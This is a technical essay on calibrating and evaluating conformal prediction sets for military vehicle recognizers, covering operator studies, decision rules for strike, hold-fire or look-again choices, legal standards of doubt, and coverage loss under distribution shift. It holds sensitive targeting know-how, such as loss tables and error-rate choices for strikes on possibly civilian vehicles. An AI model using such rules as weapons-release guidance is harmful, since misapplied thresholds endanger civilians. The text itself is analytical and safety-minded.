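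Conformal risk control can keep this harm below a chosen limit, just as it limits missed objects. The loss for a calibration image is 1 if the person's unaided answer was right but the set omits the true label, and 0 otherwise. With 99 calibration images and a limit of 5%, the sets may cause harm on at most four of the images. In the experiments, every design that removed any labels caused some harm, and the settings that gave people the highest accuracy exceeded a 1% limit. The guarantee also depends on the assumption about smaller sets, which no experiment can verify directly because nobody can observe the same person making the same decision under two different sets. A weaker assumption about average accuracy can be tested, but Straitouri and colleagues found that it often leaves a wide range of possible harm.

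Requiring operators to choose from the prediction set looks especially risky when exchangeability is in doubt. Their accuracy can't exceed the sets' coverage, so if a shift reduced coverage to 72%, an operator who is right 76% of the time alone would do worse with the system. Operators also can't report a vehicle that isn't on the recognizer's list. The evidence from noisy photographs seems too weak to justify removing operators' ability to disagree with a military recognizer.

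The closest evidence from professionals comes from medicine. Straitouri and colleagues cite a study of a Google tool that gives physicians and nurses sets of possible skin conditions. The tool improved diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases. However, a clinic consultation is very different from identifying a vehicle in combat.

### Unequal benefits across groups

Prediction sets can raise people's average accuracy while helping more with some groups of cases than others, which researchers call disparate impact. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues tested this with human participants in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024, published at a 2025 conference). Cresswell's slides, *Conformal Prediction* (2025), describe three tasks: classifying images of people in different age groups, recognizing emotions expressed by men and women, and classifying biographies of men and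 women. Participants had no help, ordinary sets with marginal coverage, or sets calibrated to give every group the same coverage.

Ordinary sets caused some disparate impact in two of the three tasks, and sets with equal coverage across groups caused much more in all three. Equalizing coverage requires larger sets for groups that the model handles badly and smaller sets for groups that it handles well. People choose better from smaller sets, so they gain most on the groups that the model handles well. The researchers recommend equalizing average set size across groups instead, which reduced disparate impact in their data.

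This result complicates the case for class-conditional calibration of target recognizers. If a developer raises coverage of civilian trucks by adding "civilian truck" to many sets where the label is in doubt, operators still have to tell civilian trucks from military ones, and they may improve less on civilian trucks than on tanks. But equal set sizes could leave the true label out of far more sets for civilian vehicles. Where such an omission could lead to an attack on civilians, equal coverage seems the safer choice, even if it makes operators' accuracy less equal. The trial's groups were defined by age and gender rather than true class, so its results may not carry over to vehicle types. A developer can check by measuring operators' accuracy separately for civilian and military vehicles.

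### Several people working from the same set

Military identification may involve more than one person. In *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, Paat and Shen (2025) studied how a system might combine several people's answers. For each image, their method selects people whose unaided answers fall inside the prediction set and whose past errors suggest they are likely to be right. These people then choose from the set, and the method usually takes the majority answer. It was more accurate than selecting people at random or those who agreed with the majority.

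This was a simulation, however. Paat and Shen took real answers that people had given for two collections of images without seeing any sets, and used a statistical model of how those people would have chosen from sets. They also assumed that people's answers were independent, but analysts looking at the same blurred image may well make the same mistake. The selection rule adds another danger after a shift, because if a prediction set omits the true label, the method excludes everyone who identified the object correctly. A safer system would probably treat their disagreement with the set as a warning.

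### Displays for military operators

Research on military displays uses more realistic tasks but hasn't focused on conformal sets. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) tests two ways to show uncertain target identities on a tactical map. One printed the probabilities next to each target at all times, and the other showed a dot that users had to hover over to see them. Permanent labels gave users better situational awareness (their understanding of what was happening around them) and ensured that they read all the probabilities.

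The test used a simulated military operation, which is closer to target recognition than photographs of household objects are. But it had few users and only two designs. The simulation also paused at each decision point while researchers assessed the users' awareness, so the test provides little evidence about decisions under time pressure. Permanent labels may work less well for prediction sets, since ten targets with four labels each would put 40 names on the map.

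The way a soldier's headset marks targets can affect what the soldier notices. According to *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), a study by the US Army and its research partners, strong visual cues can make people miss targets the system hasn't marked, and showing uncertainty about the classification may reduce this effect. In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano studied displays that combine a threat or no-threat assessment with an estimate of the algorithm's uncertainty. They warn that imperfect recognition aids can increase false alarms and narrow a soldier's attention.

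Undetected vehicles get no prediction set, so a display that draws attention to the sets could also make those vehicles easier to overlook. Trials that score only the choice of label would not measure this effect. A realistic trial would need to include unmarked vehicles, enforce a deadline, and withhold the correct answers until the end. It should also include some missions in which coverage has fallen without the operators' knowledge, to measure how long they keep trusting the sets.

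## Deciding what to do with a set of labels

An operator given a prediction set still has to decide what to do. In the five-label example, the system reported "military truck" (0.46) and "civilian truck" (0.41) at 90% coverage, and left out "bus" (0.07) and the two other military labels. The operator could strike based on the most likely label, hold fire, look again with another sensor, or pass the image to an analyst.

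### Four responses to the two-truck set

An operator who drops the second label and keeps only the most likely one loses the 90% guarantee, because it applies to the whole set. Even if the softmax scores were accurate probabilities, "military truck" would be right only 46% of the time, and the vehicle would be a civilian truck or a bus 48% of the time.

Holding fire avoids acting on a wrong label, but it makes no use of the fact that the system has narrowed five possible labels down to two kinds of truck. If the truck is military, it may also escape.

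A second sensor adds information but causes delay. If the operator keeps only the labels that appear in both sensors' 90% sets, coverage may fall to 80%, because each set may miss the true label 10% of the time. Calibrating each sensor for 95% coverage would bring the combined coverage back to at least 90%.

An analyst can use facts that weren't available to the recognizer, such as where the truck came from. But a list of labels alone hides the scores, so the analyst can't tell whether two labels scored 0.46 and 0.41 or 0.20 and 0.78. The experiments with online participants suggest that the analyst is also unlikely to choose a label outside the set.

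### Guarding against the worst label in the set

To compare these responses, we need to say how bad each outcome would be. The losses below are invented, with a wrong strike 20 times as bad as a missed target. "Look again" covers both the second sensor and the analyst, and its losses reflect the delay and the risk of losing the target.

| Response | Loss if the vehicle is military | Loss if the vehicle is civilian |
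|---|---|---|
| Strike | 0 | 100 |
| Hold fire | 5 | 0 |
| Look again | 2 | 1 |

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, argue that prediction sets are the right summary for someone who wants protection against bad outcomes. Their rule is to find the worst loss that each response could bring if the true label is in the set, then choose the response whose worst loss is smallest:

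$$a^*(C) = \arg\min_{a}\; \max_{y \in C}\; \ell(a,y),$$

where $\ell(a,y)$ is the loss from response $a$ when the true label is $y$. For the two-truck set, the worst losses are 100 for striking, 5 for holding fire and 2 for looking again, so the rule says to look again.

The rule guarantees that whenever the set contains the true label, the actual loss can't exceed the worst loss in the set. With 90% coverage, the loss stays within its stated limit in at least 90% of cases. Kiyani and colleagues prove that for any error rate below 50%, no other rule based on the sets alone gives better limits in the worst case. They also prove that someone with this goal loses nothing by seeing only a set, provided the developer designs the sets around the losses. Ordinary conformal sets ignore the losses and don't have this property.

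They tested the approach on chest X-rays with four possible diagnoses and four responses, one of which was further testing. A system that acted on calibrated probabilities took no action for over 60% of COVID-19 patients. With sets designed around the payoffs and an error rate of 2%, that share fell below 10%, while the average payoff fell by less than 5%.

However, the comparison seems somewhat unfair to the probability-based system. The payoff table gave 10 points for leaving a healthy patient alone and 4 for testing one. For a patient with COVID-19, it gave 0 points for taking no action and 8 for testing. If those were the only two possibilities, taking no action would have the higher average payoff whenever the patient was more than 57% likely to be healthy. The table penalized missed infections fairly lightly, and a heavier penalty would have made the probability-based system more cautious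 too.

### The case for calibrated probabilities

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, doubt that sets are generally the better decision aid. A decision maker who knows the losses and has calibrated probabilities can calculate the best action. A set doesn't show which of its labels are more credible, so there is no single best way to use it unless the decision maker cares only about the worst case.

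Let $p$ be the probability that the vehicle is civilian. The expected losses are $100p$ for striking, $5(1-p)$ for holding fire and $2-p$ for looking again. Striking has the lowest expected loss if $p$ is below about 2%, holding fire if it is above 75%, and looking again otherwise. For the truck, $p$ is 0.48, and the expected losses are 48, 2.6 and 1.5. Both approaches therefore lead to another look.

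They lead to different decisions when the image is clearer. Suppose the recognizer gives another vehicle 0.80 for "military truck", 0.15 for "civilian truck" and 0.05 for the two other military labels together. Only "military truck" passes the cut-off of 0.18. Striking now has a worst-case loss of 0 within the set, so the rule of Kiyani and colleagues selects a strike. If the scores are accurate, that strike has a 15% chance of hitting a civilian truck and an expected loss of 15, compared with 1.85 for looking again.

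Hullman and colleagues also object that the link between coverage and the decision maker's goals is unclear. Suppose two systems each miss the true label for 100 objects in 1,000, so both have 90% coverage. If one only confuses tanks with carriers, its misses don't affect the decision to strike, but if the other reports 100 civilian trucks as {military truck}, it could lose 10,000 points.

Their argument requires accurate probabilities. A 2% limit would be meaningless if the probabilities were off by an average of 18 percentage points, as they were for the worst network in Lee and Kim's radar test. Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that the data needed to calibrate probabilities for every label grow exponentially with the number of labels. But the decision to strike depends only on the probability that the vehicle is civilian, so a developer could calibrate that probability alone.

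Calibrated probabilities can also mislead someone who knows more than the model. A probability of 15% may be right on average for images like this one but wrong for a truck that an analyst watched leave an ammunition depot. Prediction sets don't solve this problem. Suppose an analyst knows that civilian trucks outnumber military ones nine to one on a certain road, and sees the two-truck set with its 90% coverage. The analyst might split the 90% nine to one, getting 81% for "civilian truck" and 9% for "military truck". Hullman and colleagues list this as a plausible but mistaken strategy, because it ignores how often the recognizer produces that set for each kind of truck.

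They accept that planning for the worst case may be reasonable in some settings, such as medicine. In targeting, where it may also seem reasonable, the worst label in the set can be much less bad than the worst label outside it, as the clear image shows.

### Counting the labels outside the set

Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, correct the rule by adding a charge for the labels that the set omits. Let $\ell_{\text{in}}(a)$ be the worst loss from response $a$ over labels in the set, and $\ell_{\text{out}}(a)$ the worst over labels outside it. If the true label falls outside the set with probability at most $\alpha$, the largest possible expected loss is

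$$L(a) = \ell_{\text{in}}(a) + \alpha \max\big(0,\; \ell_{\text{out}}(a) - \ell_{\text{in}}(a)\big).$$

The worst case puts probability $1-\alpha$ on the worst label inside the set and $\alpha$ on the worst label outside, unless the inside label is worse, in which case it gets all the probability. For the set {military truck} at $\alpha = 0.10$, striking now scores $0 + 0.10 \times 100 = 10$, holding fire scores 5 and looking again scores 2, so looking again is the best choice under the corrected rule. Striking becomes the best choice only if $\alpha$ is below 2%, the same limit as when using the probabilities.

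In Wang and Dobriban's experiments on medical diagnosis and safety-critical tasks, the method made fewer critical mistakes than the simpler rule. But their formula assumes coverage for each individual image, which no useful method can guarantee. A system with marginal coverage and a 2% error rate may miss the true labels of 20 objects out of 1,000. If it recommends a strike on only 40 objects, all 20 misses could be among them.

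Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, address this weakness in the earlier work. They require coverage separately for each response:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y \in C(X) \mid \text{the rule chooses } a\big) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every response } a.$$

If the system strikes only when the set has no civilian label, then whenever it strikes a listed civilian vehicle, the set has left out the correct label. Holding the error rate for strikes to 2% would therefore limit such strikes to 2% of all strikes, as long as the data are exchangeable. Calibration is difficult because changing a threshold changes the sets, and therefore which objects the system strikes. Zhu and colleagues calibrate the thresholds for all responses together, which substantially lowered the error rates of individual responses on two real datasets. The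 method can be overly cautious near the boundary between two responses, where it may choose the safer one.

Whichever method a developer chooses, showing with 95% confidence that it meets a 2% limit takes a test of at least 149 independent recommended strikes, even if all of them are correct. If 2% of recommended strikes were wrong, a test of that size would still have about a 5% chance of finding no error.

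### The legal rule on doubt

The law of armed conflict has its own rules for uncertain targets. Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52 covers objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. If there is doubt about whether such an object is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it isn't. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective.

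The literal wording of the presumption in Article 52 fits a known civilian truck that may be carrying ammunition better than it fits a truck of unknown type. The duty to verify may therefore matter more for the set with two truck labels. That duty seems to require using a second sensor if one is available and the delay is acceptable.

The treaty doesn't specify how much doubt is enough. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) collects the positions states have taken in their military manuals and a commentary from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

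| Source | Standard |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary | Even "slight doubt" calls for more information |
| United Kingdom | The presumption applies only if there is "substantial doubt" |
| France and Spain | "Reasonable certainty" that the target is lawful |
| Norway | More likely than not that the target is lawful |
| United States | An honest, good-faith belief, based on more than speculation |

The United States is not a party to the protocol but accepts the principle of distinguishing civilians from military targets as customary law. Many lawyers reject the ICRC commentary's standard as unrealistic, since intelligence in war is rarely complete. Only Norway's standard, "more likely than not", translates easily into a number, but applying it that way may give civilians little protection. The truck's three military labels have a combined score of 0.52. A system that treated the scores as probabilities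 and the labels as legal status could count this as meeting Norway's standard and strike, although the duty to verify would remain.

Sari thinks it is misguided to look for one fixed threshold, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage at stake and the harm a mistake would cause. The payoff table is similar in that its 2% limit came from the losses, but states have not agreed on any such losses.

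### Uncertainty in autonomous targeting

Lawyers disagree about whether a machine may apply the rule on doubt. In the Lieber Institute post *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), the law professor Charles Trumbull states that these obligations apply to humans, who cannot delegate them to machines. According to Sari, the ICRC takes a similar view and wants people to make the legal assessment before they activate the weapon.

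Sari replies that the duty to verify concerns the specific object under attack. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets doesn't establish that the object in front of the sensor is a launcher and not a lorry. If a weapon finds its own targets, there is no specific object to verify when it is activated, so the machine must do some of the verification. In Sari's view, a system that withholds fire when its confidence is too low applies the presumption of civilian status. It is a separate question whether a reasonable commander would accept the system's confidence threshold.

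Both accept that the law doesn't demand certainty. Trumbull imagines a drone that recognizes 99% of armoured vehicles but mistakes 10% of school buses for them. If it encountered ten armoured vehicles and 100 school buses, it would strike about ten of each. Trumbull calls this error rate legally problematic at first sight, then suggests ways to reduce the danger, such as flying at night, when buses are usually empty, and keeping 500 feet away from schools.

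Existing weapons that select their own targets are mostly used on easier problems. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) notes that forces have used them against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians. The Israeli Harpy, for example, homes in on radar emissions, and Sari points out that the emission is the feature that makes the radar a target. A truck recognizer has to rely on learned visual features, which may be less closely tied to military status.

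### Holding fire when the set has a civilian label

One way to implement the duty would be to hold fire whenever the prediction set contains a civilian label. This rule would prevent a strike in the two-truck case, whatever the labels' scores. It is also easy to audit, because anyone can check which labels the system reported.

How well the rule protects civilians depends on the calibration. With a single threshold for all classes, it may not protect them at all, because a system can meet its marginal coverage target while missing every vehicle of a rare class. Class-conditional calibration at 90% limits such failures to 10% of each civilian class. But the drone in Trumbull's example also has a 10% error rate for school buses, so a system could meet its coverage guarantee for every class and still be as dangerous.

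The rule can also be too strict. With the thresholds set out earlier for 95% coverage of each class, "bus" enters every set, so the system could never fire. Pooling the civilian classes avoids this. For each image, the developer adds up the scores for "civilian truck" and "bus", and the system holds fire unless the total is lower than the total for every one of the 34 civilian calibration images. If civilian vehicles in use are exchangeable with those 34, this wrongly clears at most one civilian vehicle in 35, or 2.9%, for firing. The developer can't guarantee a lower rate without more calibration images.

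The rule seems useful as a reason to stop but unsafe as permission to fire, because a set without a civilian label doesn't prove that the target is lawful. Single-label sets can be wrong more often than the stated error rate, and the set can't contain a label that isn't on the recognizer's list, such as "ambulance". Even a correct label doesn't settle whether an attack is legal. A military truck carrying the wounded may have special protection, while a civilian truck may become a lawful target because of how the enemy uses it. Appearance is an even weaker guide for people, since a civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities can lose protection from attack.

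### Choosing the error rate

No value of $\alpha$ corresponds to a legal threshold of doubt. $\alpha$ is a procedure's error rate over many cases, while the law concerns a specific person or object and everything the attacker can feasibly learn about it. An operator might have good reason to doubt a set with 99.9% coverage, or know from other intelligence that the civilian label in a set is wrong.

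Choosing $\alpha$ is therefore a policy decision about which mistakes are acceptable. The customary 10% comes from statistical convention and has no connection with the cost of a wrong strike. For the pooled civilian rule, the choice has these consequences:

| Error rate for civilian vehicles | Fewest civilian calibration images | Civilian vehicles wrongly cleared, at most, per 1,000 on average |
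|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 100 |
| 2% | 49 | 20 |
| 1% | 99 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 1 |

A lower rate also makes the system hold fire on more military vehicles, and developers have to use labelled data to measure how many more. Commanders and their legal advisers can then weigh the two kinds of error, which seems better than a developer leaving the software at its default. If Sari is right that the required certainty varies with the stakes, one rate is unlikely to suit every mission. For example, a launcher about to fire on a city may justify a higher risk of error than a supply truck would.

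They also need to fix the error rate $\alpha$ for each kind of mission in advance, because the guarantee assumes that nobody chose it after seeing the result. In the two-truck set, "civilian truck" has the lower score, so an operator could raise $\alpha$ until only "military truck" remained. The display would then show a single label with a stated coverage rate, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

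## Checking whether calibration data match the mission

An error rate of 2% for civilian vehicles holds only if the vehicles encountered on the mission are exchangeable with those in the calibration set. Nobody can prove this in advance, because the mission data don't exist yet. But an assessor can look for the usual causes of a mismatch and work out how much some of them would reduce coverage.

### Repeated views of the same vehicle

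If a developer reports 2,000 calibration images, the assessor should ask how many vehicles they show. Suppose they show 20 vehicles, with 100 images of each. Images of the same vehicle share its paint, damage and surroundings, so their scores tend to be alike. If an image of a new vehicle were shuffled into the 2,000, it would be easy to pick out because its vehicle would be the only one that appears once. The 2,001 images are therefore not exchangeable.

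If the mission will bring new vehicles, the method in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) restores the guarantee by drawing one observation at random from each group, here each vehicle, and calibrating on those. The 20 vehicles give $n = 20$, just above the 19 needed for 95% coverage, and the threshold is the highest of the 20 scores. A 99% target would need 99 vehicles, however many images the developer had of each.

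This method ignores 1,980 images, and a different random draw could give a different threshold. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, use every image but give each vehicle the same total weight. With $K$ vehicles and $N_k$ images of vehicle $k$, each image of that vehicle has the weight

$$\frac{1}{(K+1)\,N_k}.$$

The remaining weight of $1/(K+1)$ goes to an infinitely high score, which stands for the new vehicle. The threshold is the lowest score at which the cumulative weight reaches $1-\alpha$. In the example, each image weighs 1/2,100, so the threshold for 95% coverage is the 1,995th smallest score, whereas the ordinary formula would take the 1,901st. If the vehicles are exchangeable with one another, and so are the images of each vehicle, the prediction set from the weighted threshold contains the true label of a new vehicle's image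 with probability at least 95%.

Weighting vehicles equally matters most when some have many more images than others. Suppose 1,810 of 2,000 calibration images show one easily recognized truck, and the rest show 19 harder vehicles, with ten images each. The ordinary threshold for 90% coverage is the 1,801st smallest score, which could belong to the truck. The sets could then omit the true label in every image of the other 19 vehicles.

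The groups can also be flights or sites. If all 20 vehicles stood on one test range and the mission is somewhere else, the developer has data from only one site, but 95% coverage at a new site would require data from 19. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) extends the method to new groups in which some cases already have labels, such as a site where troops have identified a few of the vehicles.

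Repeated views also widen the spread of coverage beyond what the Beta formula gives. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, shows that, for $n$ images in groups of $m$, the variance of coverage is approximately

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big],$$

where $p$ is the target coverage and $\rho$ measures how strongly two images of the same vehicle tend to fall on the same side of the threshold. Dividing $n$ by the bracket gives the number of independent images that would be equally informative. The table applies this to the 2,000 images at 90% coverage.

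| Correlation $\rho$ | Equivalent independent images | Standard deviation of coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 0.7 points |
| 0.05 | 336 | 1.6 points |
| 0.2 | 96 | 3.1 points |
| 0.5 | 40 | 4.8 points |
| 1 | 20 | 6.7 points |

The formula is accurate when there are many groups, so with 20 vehicles it is only a rough guide. The developer must estimate $\rho$ at the threshold, because the correlation between the scores can be misleading. Noonan constructs a case in which the scores have zero correlation but the variance is still 44% higher than for independent data. The effective sample size also depends on the quantile at which the threshold is set. In a collection of documents, the same 1,000 rows were worth about 217 independent ones for a threshold at the median and about 621 at the 95th percentile.

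A random split into calibration and test images won't reveal any of this, because near-identical views of the same vehicle end up in both sets. The assessor should ask for a split by vehicle.

### A different mix of classes

Coverage can fall even if every type of vehicle looks exactly as it did in calibration. The system described earlier, with 95% coverage of military vehicles and 45% of civilian trucks, reached 90% overall only because civilian trucks were 10% of cases. On a supply route where they make up half, coverage is

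$$0.50 \times 0.95 + 0.50 \times 0.45 = 0.70.$$

The assessor can check this by measuring coverage for each class and recalculating the average for every mix of classes the mission might bring. In the worst mix, coverage falls to that of the worst class, here 45%. If calibration has secured at least 90% coverage for each class, the average stays at or above 90% whatever the mix. A developer who knows the new mix can also correct for it by reweighting the calibration data.

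Mehrtens and colleagues tested conformal prediction on microscope images of tissue with and without tumours. When they took test images from the same clinics as the calibration images but changed the proportions of the two classes, coverage no longer met the target. They warn that practitioners easily miss this kind of shift because the images look normal.

### Vehicles of unlisted types

Target types missing from the label list reduce coverage on any mission, as they do for the open-set radar recognizers. If they make up 20% of objects, covering 90% of the rest gives 72% coverage overall, and no threshold could raise it above 80%.

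Coverage can fall below the target of $1-\alpha$ even when the data are exchangeable. In *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out that standard methods implicitly assume that every possible label has already appeared in the data. They prove that if the next case has a new label with probability $\nu$, coverage can be as low as $1-\alpha-\nu$ and can't exceed $1-\nu$. For $\alpha = 0.10$ and $\nu = 0.20$, coverage lies between 70% and 80%.

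The assessor can estimate $\nu$ by counting how many types appear exactly once in the records. If new types are still turning up one at a time, more are probably to come. This idea goes back to the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Xie and colleagues use a slightly more cautious version,

$$\frac{M_1+1}{n+1},$$

where $M_1$ is the number of types seen once among $n$ cases. If a log of 199 encountered vehicles has 19 types that appear once, the estimate is 20/200, or 10%. The assessor should add the share of vehicles whose types are in the log but not on the recognizer's list.

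Xie and colleagues also add a "joker" label that stands for every type not yet seen. They allocate part of the permitted error rate to a test of whether the object could be of a new type, and include the joker in the set unless the test rules out that possibility. The set can then cover an unknown vehicle, but the operator learns only that the vehicle may be of a new type.

Both the estimate and the joker assume that the logged vehicles are exchangeable with those on the mission. Vehicles on a test range don't meet this condition, because somebody chose them. A peacetime log doesn't meet it either if the enemy has kept a new vehicle hidden until the war.

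### New terrain, weather and sensors

A recognizer may have learned to identify the ground around a vehicle. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested this by blanking out the vehicle in radar images. On MSTAR, a network could still identify the vehicle type in 73.3% of images, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten types. Its 99.1% accuracy on complete images did not reveal the problem.

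Shaya then used ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection of radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types. The network was trained on images of two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested on images of a factory area, a town and woodland.

| What the network saw | Correct on held-out images of the training scenes | Correct on new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
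| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

The network did better on new scenes when the background was completely hidden. A second network, previously trained on about 180,000 radar images, relied on the background even more.

Shaya did not build prediction sets, but their coverage can be roughly bounded. For a network that is right on 96.8% of calibration images, a 90% target would probably put the softmax cut-off above 0.5. Each set would then contain at most one label, so coverage on the new scenes could not exceed the network's accuracy there, 22.8%. Before accepting a recognizer, an assessor should ask for its accuracy with the vehicle blanked out. If this is far above chance, calibration on one kind of terrain is weak evidence of coverage on another.

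The angle at which the radar looks down on the vehicle matters too. Shaya kept the amount of training data fixed and measured accuracy at angles missing from it. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30°, and 26% at 45°. Training on more angles didn't help unless one of them was closer to the test angle. Accuracy on vehicle types without training images at the test angle can be even lower when other types have them. At a 45° gap, accuracy was 22.4% when no type had training images at the test angle. When most types had them, accuracy on the few types without them fell to 9.0%, and the network mostly misclassified these as types that had them.

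Weather coverage is often narrow. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) reports that most images in the collection it introduced were taken between 8 p.m. and 2 a.m., in light wind and without rain or snow. A calibration set drawn from these images would contain little or no evidence about wet ground or storms. The assessor should count the separate vehicles in the calibration set for each combination of terrain, weather, sensor and viewing angle expected on the mission. A combination with fewer than 19 vehicles can't support its own threshold for 95% coverage, and one with none is untested.

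Changes in equipment and procedure can break the coverage guarantee even in controlled settings. Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks on tissue images from three clinics, where about 97.6% of the networks' answers were correct. Coverage met its target on new images from these clinics but not on images from two others. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the two new clinics restored coverage to its target. Armed forces can also recalibrate when they change sensors, but they can't easily get 1,000 labelled images from enemy-held territory.

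### Synthetic calibration images

Developers who lack real images may calibrate on simulated ones, which come with perfect labels. In *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues (2026) tried this for a search-and-rescue robot (the "SAR" of their title) whose network classifies patches of ground as gravel, grass and so on. They calibrated on rendered images of a disaster arena and tested on photographs of a physical copy of the arena.

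Standard conformal sets contained all five labels for every patch, so coverage was 100% but the sets were useless. The researchers attribute this to the network rather than to the change from simulation to reality. The network nearly always assigns almost all the probability to one label, even when that label is wrong, so 87% of the calibration scores were almost 1, the highest possible value.

When the researchers softened the network's probabilities, the sets became slightly smaller, with about four labels each. At a 90% target, the sets covered 93.0% of the real patches but only 86.2% of new simulated ones, so the simulation did not cause the low coverage. One possible cause is that the researchers chose the amount of softening using the calibration images, which breaks the conditions of the guarantee. Another is that the thousands of test patches came from only 52 simulated images and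 72 photographs. When the researchers accounted for this grouping, their uncertainty intervals for the network's accuracy and calibration error became about three times as wide.

A second network in the same study was 54.0% accurate on simulated images and 98.5% accurate on real ones, but only because it labelled much less of the scene in the real images. It labelled 6.0% of the pixels in simulated images and 1.0% in real ones. An assessor should therefore compare synthetic and real images on coverage, average set size, and the share of objects that get any label. The study covers one arena and fairly similar images, so it can't show that simulation is safe for calibration. A developer with few real images would probably do better to train on synthetic ones and save the real ones for calibration.

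### An opponent who responds to the system

An opponent, unlike terrain or weather, might adapt to the recognizer. If vehicles under one kind of netting survive more often, the opponent will soon use it on more vehicles. Later images then depend on how the system handled earlier ones, which violates exchangeability.

Suppose the netting makes the sets omit the true label every time, and the opponent puts it on half of the vehicles. Coverage falls from 90% to 45%. Average coverage across disguises is a poor measure of this danger. If a test team tries 20 disguises, and 19 leave coverage at 90% while one reduces it to zero, the average is still 85.5%, but a competent opponent will look for the one that works. The assessor should ask for the lowest coverage the test team achieved and how long the team had to try.

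Adding disguised targets to the calibration set helps only against the disguises included. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, note that if a new case comes from a distribution unlike anything in the data, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

### How far coverage can fall

There is a limit to the damage from a shift if we know how far apart the calibration data and the mission data are. Let $P$ be the probability distribution of the calibration cases, each an image with its true label, and let $Q$ be the distribution of the mission cases. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event $A$:

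$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Assume the calibration cases are independent draws from $P$ and the mission case is a separate draw from $Q$.

1. Once the developer has calibrated the system, the threshold $\hat q$ is a fixed number. Let $A$ be the collection of all pairs of image and label with a score at or below $\hat q$. The prediction set contains the true label exactly when the new case belongs to $A$.
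2. Coverage is therefore $P(A)$ for cases like the calibration data and $Q(A)$ on the mission. By the definition of the distance, $Q(A) \ge P(A) - d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)$.
3. This is true for every possible calibration set, so it is also true on average. The ordinary guarantee says that the average of $P(A)$ is at least $1-\alpha$.

Together these steps give

$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha-d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q).$$

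Coverage falls below the target by at most the total variation distance between the calibration and mission distributions. If the share of civilian trucks rises from 10% to 50% and nothing else changes, the distance is 0.40. With a 90% target, the bound then guarantees 50% coverage, while actual coverage was 70%. If 20% of objects are of unlisted types, the distance is 0.20 and the bound guarantees 70%, close to the actual 72%.

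Barber and colleagues prove a more general bound that doesn't require independence. Let $Z$ be the whole sequence of calibration cases followed by the new case, and let $Z^i$ be the same sequence with the new case and the $i$-th calibration case swapped. Let $R$ replace each case by its nonconformity score. Then

$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde w_i\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(R(Z), R(Z^i)\big).$$

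Ordinary split conformal prediction sets every weight $\tilde w_i$ to $1/(n+1)$. A developer may choose other weights, for example to favour recent images, but must fix them in advance. If the data are exchangeable, swapping two cases does not change the data's joint distribution, so every distance is zero and the ordinary guarantee holds.

The general bound is looser in simple cases. For independent data, each distance can be almost twice $d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)$. In the civilian truck example, the general bound computed from the 0.40 distance guarantees only about 26% coverage, compared with 50% from the direct argument. However, the general bound depends on the scores rather than the images, so a change in the images that doesn't affect the scores doesn't lower the guaranteed coverage.

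### Why the distance is seldom known

To calculate the distance, an assessor would need to know how often each kind of image and label will occur on the mission. Estimating this is infeasible for images with thousands of pixels. It is much easier for the scores, but the scores that matter are those of the true labels, so the assessor would need labelled mission images. With enough of these to compare the scores, the assessor could measure coverage directly.

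Unlabelled images from the mission area are easier to get, but the distance between sets of images can be a very poor guide to how much performance will fall. Argüello Ron and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell simulated images from photographs. It correctly ranked a random pair of one simulated image and one photograph 99.9% of the time, which implies a total variation distance of at least 0.95. At that distance, the bound would allow coverage to fall to zero, yet the accuracy of the ground classifier fell by only 2.3 percentage points.

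Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, found that common measures of shift didn't predict how much coverage would fall either. Lee studied eight prediction tasks on business records from a supply chain. The models trained on data from before February 2020, calibration used data from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the test data came from after July 2020. The target coverage was 90%. Coverage fell from 90.8% to 13.7% for predictions of payment terms but stayed at 99.9% for predictions of the sales office. Across the eight tasks, the drop ranged from 0.1 to 77.1 percentage points.

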